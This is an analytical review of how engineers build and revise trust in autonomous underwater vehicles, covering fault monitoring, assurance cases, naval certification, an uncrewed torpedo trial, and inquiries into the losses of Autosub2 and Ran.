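A simple calculation shows what monitoring is worth in each setting. Call a fault critical if it would cause the loss of the vehicle unless something intervened. For one mission, the probability of loss is then:

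Loss = f(1 − d·r) + (1 − f)·a·l

- f is the chance of a critical fault.
- d is the chance that the monitor detects it.
- r is the chance that the safe response then succeeds.
- a is the chance that a healthy vehicle has a false alarm and aborts.
- l is the chance of losing a healthy vehicle because of a needless abort.

The first part of the formula covers vehicles with a critical fault, which survive only if the monitor detects it and the response works. The second part covers healthy vehicles that a false alarm puts in danger. The following figures are illustrative. Unless the table gives another value, f is 0.10, d is 0.9 and a is 0.05:

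| | Open water (r = 0.95, l = 0.01) | Under ice (r = 0.3, l = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10% | 10% |
| With the monitor | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| With the monitor and half as many critical faults (f = 0.05) | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| With a better monitor (d = 0.99) | 0.6% | 7.9% |

In open water, the monitor prevents most losses, and improving it helps slightly more than halving the number of critical faults. A team with little time before launch could reasonably spend it improving the monitor. Under ice, halving the number of critical faults nearly halves the risk, while the same improvement to the monitor lowers it by only 0.3 percentage points, because the vehicle usually cannot save itself even when it detects the fault.

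Monitoring therefore reduces risk only when the safe response it triggers succeeds. Raising the chance that the response succeeds under ice from 0.3 to 0.7 would cut the risk to 4.6%, as would halving the number of faults. For a mission under ice, money may be better spent on a second thruster or a larger energy reserve than on a better monitor.

#### The cost of false alarms

With these figures, the monitor does more harm than good under ice if healthy vehicles have more than a 15% chance of a false alarm, because needless aborts then lose more vehicles than the monitor saves. In open water, surfacing is so safe that the monitor would save more vehicles than it lost even if every mission ended in a false alarm.

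Measured rates can be well above 15%. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports how false alarms increase when software has to detect more cases of propeller damage on a flying drone. No AUV study cited here gives such a complete set of figures. If these rates applied to whole missions of the illustrative AUV, the losses would be:

| Faults detected | False alarms | Loss in open water | Loss under ice |
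|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 20.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| 90% | 46.0% | 1.9% | 15.6% |
| 95% | 69.4% | 1.6% | 19.6% |

The most sensitive setting is the safest in open water but the most dangerous under ice, where all three settings are worse than no monitor. The drone paper accepts 20.4% false alarms on the grounds that missed faults do more harm, which is often true of a drone but would be wrong under ice.

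The rates also depend heavily on the test. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* reports that the software detected 93% of cases in which a blade had 10% damage, using a threshold that only 5% of scores from healthy flights exceeded. A monitor that good would also reduce the risk under ice, but only slightly, to 8.1%.

A milder first response can also reduce the harm from false alarms. If the vehicle responds to an alarm by slowing down and checking a second sensor, and aborts only if the alarm persists, most false alarms delay it by a few minutes. That delay is acceptable when the battery is weak, but not when the vehicle is about to hit the ice.

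#### Faults that both checks would find

The calculation treats the work before launch and the monitor as independent, which is usually too optimistic. Engineers have often built monitors for the same faults they think to look for in the workshop. In the illustration, 9 of the 10 percentage points of critical faults are detectable. If the work before launch removes 5 points, all of them detectable, the risk in open water falls only from 1.5% to 1.2%, while under ice it still falls from 8.2% to about 4.8%.

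In open water, the best use of time before launch is therefore to look for faults the monitor would miss. Under ice, any critical fault is worth removing, including those the monitor would detect.

### The case for relying more on monitoring

Engineers cannot check a vehicle against conditions they have not imagined. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots with learned controllers will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, in which their behaviour is hard to predict. Hodge and colleagues write that safety guarantees from before launch no longer hold once a system leaves its operating limits, so a monitor has to detect when it does. A measurement taken at the underside of a glacier can be better evidence of conditions there than any amount of simulation before launch.

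Monitoring can also be the only practical option for learned components, since nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising ice. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex design for this reason, to limit what the learned controller may do without verifying all of it. A team that updates the controller between dives may not need to repeat every check, provided the monitor and the backup stay the same and still cover the mission.

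ASTM presents run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance", but only for the complex function. The standard requires designers to develop the monitor, the switch and the backup to whatever level of assurance the safety assessment calls for, and it advises them not to use monitoring to make up for poor design. The work before launch shifts from a program too large to check fully to a few that are small enough. This considerably reduces the work when a simple backup can keep the vehicle safe, as in open water. Under ice, the backup may have to navigate for many kilometres and avoid obstacles, which would make it nearly as complex as the controller it replaces.

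### The case against

A monitor can fail too, sometimes for the same reason as the system it monitors. If the navigation software and its monitor both rely on a badly calibrated compass, the monitor will miss the error while the vehicle heads the wrong way. A second copy of the software does not help, since it contains the same mistakes. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power stations, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults present in every identical copy, and engineers respond by using different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or sensors, because copies of a learned component are likely to share its faults. This is a further reason to use a plain echo sounder to check a network that interprets sonar images.

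Monitoring also uses energy, so a monitor that runs throughout a long dive can shorten the vehicle's range or reduce the reserve it may need to get home. Halba and colleagues estimate that running even a small language model on board can more than double the idle power consumption of an efficient long-range AUV, so they would switch the model on only after an alarm. *AI is Boosting Operational Autonomy* (Marine Technology News, 2025) cites researchers in Queensland who found that vision systems alone can use up to a third of a robot's energy.

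The strongest objection for missions under ice is that engineers have to establish d and r before launch. They can measure detection by injecting faults in a simulator or a tank, but they can only inject faults they have thought of. The measured value is likely to be too high for unexpected faults, which are the main reason for having a monitor.

Measuring how often the safe response works is harder still. By the formula for clean records, a team needs 29 successful escapes in a row to support a success rate of at least 90%, and no team will deliberately impair a vehicle under an ice shelf that many times. A team could rehearse in open water by programming the vehicle to treat a certain depth as the underside of the ice, switching off a thruster or a sensor, and checking whether the vehicle returns while staying below that depth. If the escape fails, the vehicle can still surface. These trials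 test the software, propulsion and energy reserve under realistic conditions, but not how the sonar behaves beneath fractured ice.

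## Deciding to release the system, and who answers for it

Before a launch, somebody has to decide whether to release the system, based on proofs, trial records, risk estimates and monitor tests. Regulators used to make this decision easier with prescriptive rules, such as a minimum thickness for a hull. A goal-based rule requires only that the hull survive at its working depth, and leaves the builder to show that it will. Goal-based rules suit new kinds of vehicle, for which nobody has written detailed rules, but the builder needs a way to present the evidence. Wei and colleagues report that regulators in aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence increasingly require an assurance case.

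### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Engineers usually draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. They start with the main claim and divide it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The diagram also records the context in which the claim applies, the assumptions behind it, and the justification for particular choices. Engineers mark any claim that has not yet been supported as undeveloped.

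The sketch below is for the pond AUV that Wei and colleagues studied. The claims about the controller and their evidence come from the study, and the rest is illustrative:

| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The AUV never hits a fixed obstacle at more than 0.1 metres per second | The four claims below |
| Context | Autonomous maintenance work in an enclosed pond | Description of the task |
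| Claim 1 | The sensors detect every fixed obstacle early enough | Failure rates of the electronics; detection trials still to come |
| Claim 2 | The controller then orders a speed of 0.1 metres per second | The parts of the design that implement this |
| Claim 3 | The controller never deadlocks | A proof checked by computer |
| Claim 4 | The autopilot slows the vehicle in time | Undeveloped until someone runs braking trials |
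| Assumption | The water is still | Measurements in the pond |
| Justification | At 0.1 metres per second, a collision does no serious harm | Impact tests |

Laying out the case this way makes it clear that the most rigorous evidence concerns deadlock and that the braking claim has no evidence. It also helps a team that wants to use the vehicle elsewhere. Under an ice shelf, the deadlock proof would still hold if the software were the same, but the team would need new evidence about the sensors and could no longer assume still water. A gentle collision might also do serious harm there by pinning the vehicle against the ice.

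The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each claim, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%. A perfect proof of Claim 3 would raise this only to 86%. If the reviewer is only 50% confident that the vehicle brakes in time, the chance that all four are true cannot exceed 50%, however good the other evidence is. In that case, the team should spend its remaining time on braking trials.

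Engineers can also build a case from modules, with the sonar supplier providing one argument and the vehicle maker another. Whoever combines the arguments needs to check that their contexts match. The supplier may have shown that its sonar detects a steel plate at 40 metres in a tank, while the vehicle maker's argument depends on it detecting fractured ice at that distance.

Wei and colleagues want assurance cases to be "living" documents that software re-evaluates with data from the system in operation. For an AUV under ice, the operator would see the result only after the dive. Software running onboard could act sooner, but it would be another runtime monitor.

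### What evidence is worth on a new mission

The kinds of evidence in a case differ in what they support and in how much of their value survives a change of mission:

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead | How far it carries over to a new mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The modelled software always has a stated property | The property may be too narrow, or the model wrong | Completely, if the software is the same and the assumptions still hold |
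| Tests in simulation | The software copes with the chosen scenarios | The simulator may share the software's mistakes | Only to conditions that the simulator represents |
| Tests at sea | The real vehicle works in the conditions of the trial | Corrections by the crew may hide failures | Well for leaks and motors, badly for hazards absent from the trial |
| Service history | How often the vehicle fails in normal use | The vehicle or its missions may have changed | Well to missions of the same kind |
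| Expert judgement | A probability where there are few data | Experts may picture different situations or share a bias | To any mission the experts can picture, with growing uncertainty |
| Supplier reputation | The usual quality of the supplier's work | A new product may have little in common with earlier ones | Weakly, and mostly to similar products |

The reviewer has to ask which evidence bears on each claim, because no single ranking of these kinds of evidence works for all of them. A proof is the best evidence that a controller cannot deadlock, but it doesn't help estimate how many crevasses lie along a route. An expert's guess may be the only evidence for that estimate, even though it is poor evidence about deadlock.

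The reviewer also has to check whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a vehicle has a 50% chance of being good enough for a mission, and that good vehicles pass a set of trials 95% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the vehicle is good to 70%. If an expert who approves 90% of good vehicles and 30% of poor ones then examines the vehicle independently and approves it, the probability rises to 88%. If the expert only reads the trial report and approves every vehicle that passed, the approval adds no evidence and the probability stays at 70%.

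### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go into service. Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argue that the format therefore encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and explain away the rest.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, and the people responsible for it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years.

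An AUV team faces the same temptation when a ship is waiting and the scientists want their data. After repairs to Autosub3, for example, removing the actuator fault from the risk estimate was much easier to defend than removing the other faults from the same mission, because the engineers had redesigned the actuator.

Most of the proposed remedies assign someone to look for reasons why the claim is false. Leveson favours using hazard analysis to find how a system could become unsafe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, makes doubts part of the case itself. They call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", and whoever writes the case has to answer it or openly accept the remaining risk. A defeater for Claim 1 might be that a sloping surface reflects sound away from the sensor. The team could then test the sensor on sloping surfaces, restrict the vehicle to places without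 them, or record that it accepts the risk.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and a new name, "risk cases", to draw attention to what could go wrong. A new name alone probably changes little. Independent review should help more, but reviewers who see only the documents the developers selected can miss the same hazards the developers did. Reviewers should also see the fault log and have enough time to question the engineers. Software like that of Wei and colleagues can find a broken link between a claim and its evidence, but it can't detect a hazard that nobody entered.

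The Nimrod case shows that a bad assurance case can give false comfort. It doesn't show that assurance cases are worse than the alternatives, since people can complete a checklist or sign a certificate with the same bias. A written argument at least gives a sceptic specific statements to challenge.

### Who decides

Several people may have to agree to a launch, and each has a different decision to make. The owner decides how much risk to the vehicle to accept, as the National Oceanography Centre's director did by setting limits for Autosub3. An independent reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the estimate. A certifying body protects people who did not choose the risk, such as passengers on other boats. The commander or expedition leader decides on the day whether to launch, when the weather may have changed or a repair may be only hours old.

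The owner can accept a risk to the vehicle but has no right to risk sinking someone else's boat. The more people a vehicle can hurt, the stronger the case for giving an outside body the power to refuse the launch. For a scientific dive, the greater danger is that one person fills every role. A lead scientist who plans the route, judges the evidence and badly wants the data should at least have to persuade a colleague who gains nothing from the launch.

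The commander should be able to cancel a mission that everyone else has approved, because conditions on the day can reveal a danger that the assurance case left out. But pressure to go ahead is also greatest on the day, so the commander should not be able to approve a mission outside the agreed limits.

### The Royal Navy's Pacific 24

The Royal Navy found it hard to divide these responsibilities when it tried to certify an autonomous version of the Pacific 24, a small boat. Baker and Balfour's *Certifying for Operate Safely* describes the experience of NavyX, the navy's unit for experimenting with autonomy. In early October 2023, the Naval Authority Technical Group certified the boat to operate by remote control with nobody on board, but only for experiments and within limited areas. It was one of the first boats the group had certified for this.

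A naval safety argument has two parts. The platform authority, which is responsible for the vessel's engineering, argues that the vessel is "Safe to Operate", and the Royal Navy argues that its people will "Operate Safely". The division is clear on a crewed ship, but on an autonomous one software does some of the crew's work, and it is no longer obvious which part of the argument covers that work.

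The dispute over the Pacific 24 was about the risk to people outside the navy. With nobody on board, a collision could hurt only people on other vessels or in the water. At lower degrees of autonomy, the operating organisation was responsible for this risk, but for uncrewed operation the certifiers expected the platform authority to deal with it. Baker and Balfour object that engineers can supply an emergency stop that works if the link fails, but only the operators can keep other people out of the area. They want the platform authority to show that the boat behaves predictably and has adequate fail-safes, and the operators to remain responsible for any harm the boat causes while they are using it.

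Their division makes sense for a boat with a radio link, whose operators can still press the stop button. The operators of an AUV under ice have done everything they can by the time it leaves. They can fairly answer for the route, the condition of the vehicle and the decision to launch, but hardly for a hidden software fault that the developers told them was impossible. It would be sensible to record before the launch what each party knew and promised. Otherwise the operators may take the blame for every loss because they gave the last order.

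#### Goals without an agreed way to meet them

The boat had to meet goal-based standards, but nobody had fully worked out which evidence would be acceptable. During demonstrations, NavyX's experiments team had a trial plan with criteria for success, but the regulators who watched had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe. Without such criteria, a team cannot know what to prepare, and regulators can always ask for more.

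Outside certificates were not enough to decide whether to release a system. Baker and Balfour give the example of a Lloyd's Register certificate for unmanned marine systems, which mainly covers basic functions, such as whether the vessel starts and stops on command. It does not cover stopping distances or how far away the vessel can identify an object. A stopping rule depends on both distances, so naval certifiers had good reason to ask for more.

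Restrictions on use filled part of the gap. A Type 23 frigate's certificate can allow it to carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots in very rough seas, whereas the autonomous Pacific 24 could only run experiments in a predefined area. When it operated by remote control with people on board, procedures required one person on hand to press the emergency stop and a second in case the first was hurt or fell overboard. The US Navy took a similar precaution, keeping six crew members aboard a large uncrewed vessel on a 4,421-nautical-mile voyage that was 98% autonomous.

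Baker and Balfour ask whether regulators demand more of autonomous vessels than of crewed ones because they distrust the technology. They work in the organisations that build and operate such vessels, so they have an interest in the answer, but their frustration is understandable. Still, a regulator can ask for more evidence without asking for more safety. A certifier who knows how thousands of crewed ships have fared needs little new evidence about the next one, but needs more to establish that a new kind of vessel is equally safe. The complaint is stronger where the regulator can't say what evidence would be enough.

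They suggest running hundreds or thousands of simulated trials chosen by the certifying body, then checking the results with demonstrations at sea, because simulations simplify the sea and cannot be conclusive. They would also tolerate more damage to experimental boats in controlled areas, where nobody gets hurt, to learn faster. This is reasonable for a small boat, but less so for an AUV that costs millions and may be lost along with the evidence of what went wrong.

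### Whether readiness to trust needs its own score

Agencies that buy new technology often summarise its maturity in a single number. NASA developed Technology Readiness Levels in the 1970s, and they now run from 1, for the least mature technology, to 9, for a system that has worked on real missions. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scale with two dimensions, readiness and trust. The scale came from a group set up by the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

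They mainly argue that the older levels assume a human controller, whose values and common sense people largely take for granted. An autonomous spacecraft receives some of the controller's authority but lacks those qualities. Testing is also harder, because engineers can't fully reproduce the conditions of space on the ground, and a mistake in orbit can create debris that endangers other spacecraft.

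Hobbs and colleagues point out that several groups have to trust the system: the people who promote it, the engineers who build and test it, the operators who decide when to use it, and the people who want its results. A single technical score can hide disagreement among them. Engineers may consider an AUV finished while its operators cannot tell which changes of plan are normal and which are signs of a fault. The vehicle is then less ready for use than its technical level suggests, and training the operators well might help more than adding another sensor.

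A separate score is risky because developers may raise it without making the system better. If it measures how much operators trust the vehicle, a friendly interface or a series of easy demonstrations could raise it, and an operator who rightly distrusts a poor vehicle would lower it.

A better score would measure whether operators know when to rely on the vehicle. Suppose two teams each receive plans for the same 20 simulated dives, 4 of which would end in the loss of the vehicle. One team approves all 20. The other rejects 5, including the 4 dangerous ones. The vehicle is equally ready technically in both cases, but the first team would lose it on 20% of the dives it approves, and the second on none. This test should have a separate score because measuring the vehicle alone could not show that difference.

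The score would apply to one combination of team, vehicle and kind of mission, so a new crew would have to earn its own. This fits badly with how NASA qualifies and certifies spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues explain that qualification tests a design at the extremes of the conditions it should withstand, while certification audits the evidence. NASA does each only once, and qualification covers every copy as long as the design stays the same.

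### The rules in late 2026

No binding international code for autonomous ships is yet in force. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for "maritime autonomous surface ships". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code has applied since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The agency expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

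The code does not cover AUVs. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The text, in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), invites governments to apply it to smaller surface ships where practicable, but excludes warships and government ships in non-commercial service. A naval AUV would therefore be excluded on several grounds.

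Some of its procedures would still be useful for AUVs. The applicant and the national authority agree on the criteria and on a plan for assessing them, which the Pacific 24 team lacked. Approval then goes through a preliminary design, testing and a final decision. Before the full-scale tests, the authority can issue a provisional certificate for a set period and area if the individual systems have passed their own tests. If the intended use changes later, the owner has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

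Other parts of the code would not apply as well to AUVs. The code requires the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but no conventional ship travels under an ice shelf, so the owner of an AUV that does has no comparable ship to measure it against. The code also requires human oversight and control, and keeps the master responsible at all times, even when not on board. The master of an autonomous cargo ship can usually expect a communications link to it, but for an AUV out of contact, responsibility would have to rest on decisions made before it left.

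Classification societies, which set technical rules for vessels and inspect them, cover AUVs. DNV offers classification during manufacture and in service under its own rules, according to its *Unmanned underwater vehicles*. An older set of rules, DNV GL's *Unmanned Submersibles (ROV, AUV) and Underwater Working Machines* (2009), covers construction, including the operating and monitoring systems. The Japanese society ClassNK published guidelines on performance and safety in 2021, when no international standard existed, according to Marine Technology News' *ClassNK Offers Guidelines for ROV/AUVs* (2021). A certificate under such rules is good evidence that a vehicle is well built, but it does not establish that the vehicle can survive a particular route under ice.

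Navies can set their own requirements. The Australian Naval Classification Authority's *Australian Naval Classification Rules* (2024) have a separate section for AUVs. The operator must justify which type of vessel it has, and the type determines which rules it must satisfy. For example, a six-metre craft that spends most of its mission on the surface and partly submerges for a short time counts as a small surface vessel. For autonomous surface ships, DNV, a classification society, notes that the flag and coastal states hold ultimate responsibility for approval.

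Weapons require further approval. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing of autonomous weapons. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, first before development and again before fielding. The UK's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Both policies leave room for judgement about what people must do and when. If an armed submarine operates out of contact, people can be involved only before it leaves, for example by restricting its targets and where and when it may fire.

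### The torpedo launch from Excalibur

On 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy's Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine, launched a heavyweight torpedo on a test range in Scotland. Allison (2026), in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, reports that Britain and the United States called it the first launch of its kind from an allied autonomous underwater vehicle. The trial was a proof of concept to show that the American weapon and the British vehicle could work together mechanically, electrically and in software.

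In *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office describes a "historic live firing", while the US Navy describes an exercise torpedo. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, calls the weapon inert. The vehicle did launch a real torpedo, but a reader could easily take "live" to mean that it carried a warhead.

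The launch is strong evidence that the connection between vehicle and weapon can work, which nobody had shown before. It is much weaker evidence about how often it will work, since a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Release into service would also depend on claims that the trial was not designed to test:

| Claim | What the launch contributes | What release would need |
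|---|---|---|
| The vehicle can launch this torpedo | One success | Repeated launches at different depths and speeds and in different seas |
| It never launches without a valid order | Very little | Analysis of the firing circuits and software, and tests with deliberate faults |
| It fires only at permitted targets | Nothing | Trials with decoys, civilian traffic and poor sonar data |
| It behaves safely when contact fails | Nothing | Rules for when an order expires, and tests of the response |
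| A particular person has authority to fire | Nothing | Agreed command arrangements and training |

Testing alone could not support the claim about accidental launches. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reports that the experiment lasted three weeks and that engineers fitted a specialist system to fire and control the torpedo. Even if the weapon had been on board for all 21 days without an accidental launch, the upper bound on the chance of one would be about 13% a day. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 a day, the navy would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without an accidental launch. The navy would have to rely mainly on the design, for instance on a physical switch that keeps the launcher's power off until two separate systems have confirmed the order.

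Public accounts do not suggest the navy is about to put the armed vehicle into service. According to Rafidiarimanda, the next project, Cutlass, will use a different vehicle and look at command and control and how commanders might use such weapons. That work will have to settle how far in advance a person may authorise an attack. A commander who sends an armed submarine out of contact would be making the decision to fire days before the submarine finds a target, without knowing what else will be in the water.

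## Revising trust after missions, losses and changes

When a vehicle comes back, its operators can compare what it did with what they expected at launch. That comparison should affect how much they trust the system on the next mission, as should a loss, a repair or a new version of the software.

### Checking a mission that went well

The team should copy the complete logs before anyone repairs or resets anything, then look for every difference from the plan, including harmless ones. Griffiths and Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, list the faults that Autosub3's team recorded between July 2005 and March 2007. The vehicle returned from all of these missions, but under ice some of the faults could have been serious:

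| Mission | What the team could expect | What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 | Continuous data | Gaps of up to 60 seconds in the data from every part of the vehicle | The data logger |
| 392 | An end point close to the planned one | The vehicle ended up 700 m too far north and 250 m too far east | A GPS failure on the previous mission |
| 401 | Accurate navigation | Navigation was out by a factor of 1.5 | A wrong setting made the vehicle track the sea surface as if it were the seabed |
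| 402 | Steady propeller speed | The speed fell gradually during a dive | Poor insulation in the propulsion motor |

The log should include people's mistakes too. On mission 398, the operators put a couple of waypoints in the wrong place, then ended the mission early because they thought the vehicle was missing them.

The prediction is more useful if it contains a number. University of Gothenburg's *Ran* gives the vehicle's navigation error as less than 0.08% of the distance travelled, or 80 metres over 100 km. At that rate, the 300-metre errors of 2022 would have taken 375 km to build up, but Ran's maximum range was 300 km. Ordinary drift therefore could not explain them, and a reviewer would have had reason to look for another cause even though the vehicle had come back safely.

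The team then adds the results to its risk estimate. For Autosub3, *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) included ten missions without faults as well as the 28 with faults. Leaving out the fault-free missions would have overstated the vehicle's risk.

### What near misses add

Near misses reveal more about the risk of loss than safe returns do, because they are more common than losses. Suppose a team thinks its vehicle is equally likely to have a loss rate of 1% or 5% per mission, and that one serious fault in ten ends in a loss. Serious faults would then occur on 10% of missions at the lower loss rate and 50% at the higher one. After ten missions, the team's conclusion depends heavily on what it recorded:

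| What the team knows | Probability that the loss rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| The vehicle came back ten times | 60% |
| It came back ten times and never had a serious fault | 99.7% |
| It came back ten times but had a serious fault on five missions | 0.6% |

The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, and an error in it would distort the result. The 99.7% figure also depends on the team having noticed and recorded every serious fault, and a log may show no near misses only because nobody wrote them down.

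A near miss can also show how the vehicle might be lost. Autosub3 had a homing mode, in which it steered towards an acoustic signal. In July 2005, homing failed and the vehicle headed off in an uncontrolled direction. In May 2006, it did not leave homing mode after two minutes as it should have, and would have continued on its last heading indefinitely. In March 2007, the operators stopped the homing, but the vehicle kept going towards the Norwegian coast. The crew stopped it each time with an acoustic command, the last time 500 metres from the shore, but they could not have done so if it had been deep under an ice shelf.

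Wrong settings caused the failures in 2006 and 2007. By 2007 the team was using new configuration tools and, through inexperience, had not set a default the vehicle needed. A correction that exists only as a setting can be lost when the tools change. A program that prevents a mission from starting without that setting would be safer.

### Deciding that a repair has worked

After trials in Norway, Brito and colleagues removed a fault in Autosub3's propulsion motor from the risk estimate, but added a serious new fault that had appeared during the trials. Whether trials can confirm a repair depends on how often the fault occurred before it was repaired.

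The motor had lost speed on four of the seven missions from 402 to 408. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of four missions in a row without a loss of speed would be below 5%, by the formula for clean records. The Norwegian log lists faults from seven missions, but none in the propulsion motor, so the trials were good evidence that the repair had worked.

Autosub3's stern plane actuator, by contrast, flooded on only one of the 38 missions that Brito and colleagues counted. Reaching the same confidence would take 113 missions without another flood. For such a rare fault, engineers need to find the cause, reproduce it on land and show that the repaired part withstands it, for instance by testing the new actuator in a pressure tank.

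### Autosub2

According to Griffiths and Trembanis, only two AUVs had attempted missions under an ice shelf by 2007, and their operators had lost both. One disappeared on its first such mission and the other, Autosub2, on its second. Autosub2 disappeared on 16 February 2005 under 250 metres of ice, about 15 km from the edge of the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica.

Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, blames a technical failure but cannot say which, because nobody could recover the vehicle and examine it. The inquiry considered two explanations equally likely. Either an abort command had ended the mission, or the vehicle had lost power. It also estimated where the underlying fault came from:

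| Source of the fault | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operation | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These figures are judgements by the inquiry's experts, who met and had to agree on each answer. Griffiths and Trembanis warn that this can lead to groupthink. The inquiry could still recommend a useful repair without knowing the cause: it advised engineers to pay particular attention to electrical connectors and cable harnesses. A bad connection could plausibly cause either a false abort or a loss of power.

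Autosub3's log supports that advice. Badly crimped joints in the harnesses caused a network failure that aborted mission 384. On mission 415, three connectors leaked, and the power pins burned through on the one that supplied the abort system. But the log also contains many wrong settings and planning mistakes, which probably belong under operation. The inquiry's percentages concerned one loss, and a team that planned all its reliability work around them would have neglected these mistakes.

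The inquiry also found that the designers had no formal procedures for assessing reliability or technical risk, and called this a major management weakness. Its recommendations led the centre to develop the risk method it later used for Pine Island Glacier.

### Ran and Ran II

In 2022, Ran travelled more than 1,000 km under the Dotson Ice Shelf in 27 days. The University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* says that when the team returned in 2024 to repeat the surveys, Ran completed only one dive there before disappearing. Wåhlin told the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration that Dotson was the target of the last mission and that Ran was "very likely still deep under" it. This mostly settles the conflict over where Ran disappeared, since it had dived successfully under Thwaites earlier in the same expedition. The collaboration dates the loss to the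 first weekend of February, but the university says January.

The university has said that the ship was not at fault and that something unexpected happened under the ice. Stickings (2024), in *'New era' for Antarctic exploration as robot sub dives beneath ice shelf*, reports two theories. In one, the ice had changed since the earlier dive and the programmed path led Ran into danger. In the other, seals surrounded the vehicle and triggered its emergency mode, and it never found its way back. The crew had noticed more seals than usual.

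The ice can change within two years. Wåhlin and colleagues report that the western part of Dotson melts from below by about 15 metres a year, and that the youngest fractures they mapped were two to five years old. Melting alone would have given Ran more room, but a new fracture could have interrupted its navigation, and moving ice could have carried a deep ridge across its path.

The theories call for different precautions. If the ice had changed, a team should survey it again before repeating an old route. If seals were responsible, the emergency software needs to handle an obstacle that moves away. There is no log to test either theory against, and the cause may be something nobody has suggested.

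The loss should still raise the estimated risk. Under the uniform prior used earlier, the chance of losing the vehicle on the next mission after k losses in n missions is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If Ran had completed exactly 40 missions under ice, the estimate before the mission on which it was lost would have been 1/42, or 2.4%. After the loss, it would be 2/43, or 4.7%, for a similar vehicle on similar missions. One loss roughly doubles the estimate, which is a serious change, but the 40 successes still keep it below 5%.

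Ran II was bought from the same manufacturer in October 2025, according to the University of Gothenburg's *New research submarine after Ran got lost under the ice* (2025). The planned improvements to its navigation and emergency decision support are relevant to both theories, but nobody can say whether either improvement would have saved Ran.

Evertiq's *Ny undervattensrobot ska kartlägga Antarktis glaciärer* (2026) reports that Ran II will serve a six-year project with icebreaker expeditions planned for 2028 and 2030. One aim is to study the Riiser-Larsen Ice Shelf in East Antarctica. Ran's record is still useful evidence about any parts the two vehicles share, but not about the new emergency software or the ice at Riiser-Larsen. The university also plans to make Ran II available for research in the Baltic Sea. Dives there could test the new software and navigation where a crew can still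 recover the vehicle.

### The grounding of AutoNaut "Gordon"

A vehicle's good record can also give its operators false confidence in a bad plan. In autumn 2014, the uncrewed surface vessel AutoNaut "Gordon" took part in MASSMO, a British project that sent several robotic vessels to sea together. Hall (2016) reports winds of more than 70 mph and waves of more than 7 metres during the first phase. AutoNaut survived, and its maker called it "storm-proven" (Unmanned Systems Technology, *AutoNaut USV Successfully Completes First Mission*, 2014).

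On 4 November, the vessel left Plymouth for the second phase, to detect tagged fish. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funded the project, ended the mission two days later. Early on 7 November, AutoNaut ran aground during recovery and was severely damaged. Brito (2015), in *Reliability Case Notes No. 10. Board of Inquiry*, attributes the grounding to severe weather but names planning error as the most influential root cause. The last waypoint was about half a mile from the Shagstone, a rock near the harbour entrance, and from a lee shore, a coast towards which the wind was blowing. The inquiry also blamed rushed planning.

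The storm off the Isles of Scilly had shown that AutoNaut could survive heavy weather in open water. But half a mile from a lee shore, a vessel drifting at 0.5 metres per second would hit the coast in less than half an hour. The accident gave the operators good reason to distrust plans made in a hurry, but little reason to trust the hull less. A planning program could help by rejecting any waypoint too close to a lee shore for the forecast wind.

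The inquiry made recommendations for preventing further groundings, but only registered NERC users can open the full report. Griffiths and Trembanis argue that operators should share information about faults and losses openly, partly because experts judge risks better when they know which faults have led to losses. This information is especially useful for vehicles under ice, because each team has few missions of its own to learn from.

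### Getting evidence out before a loss

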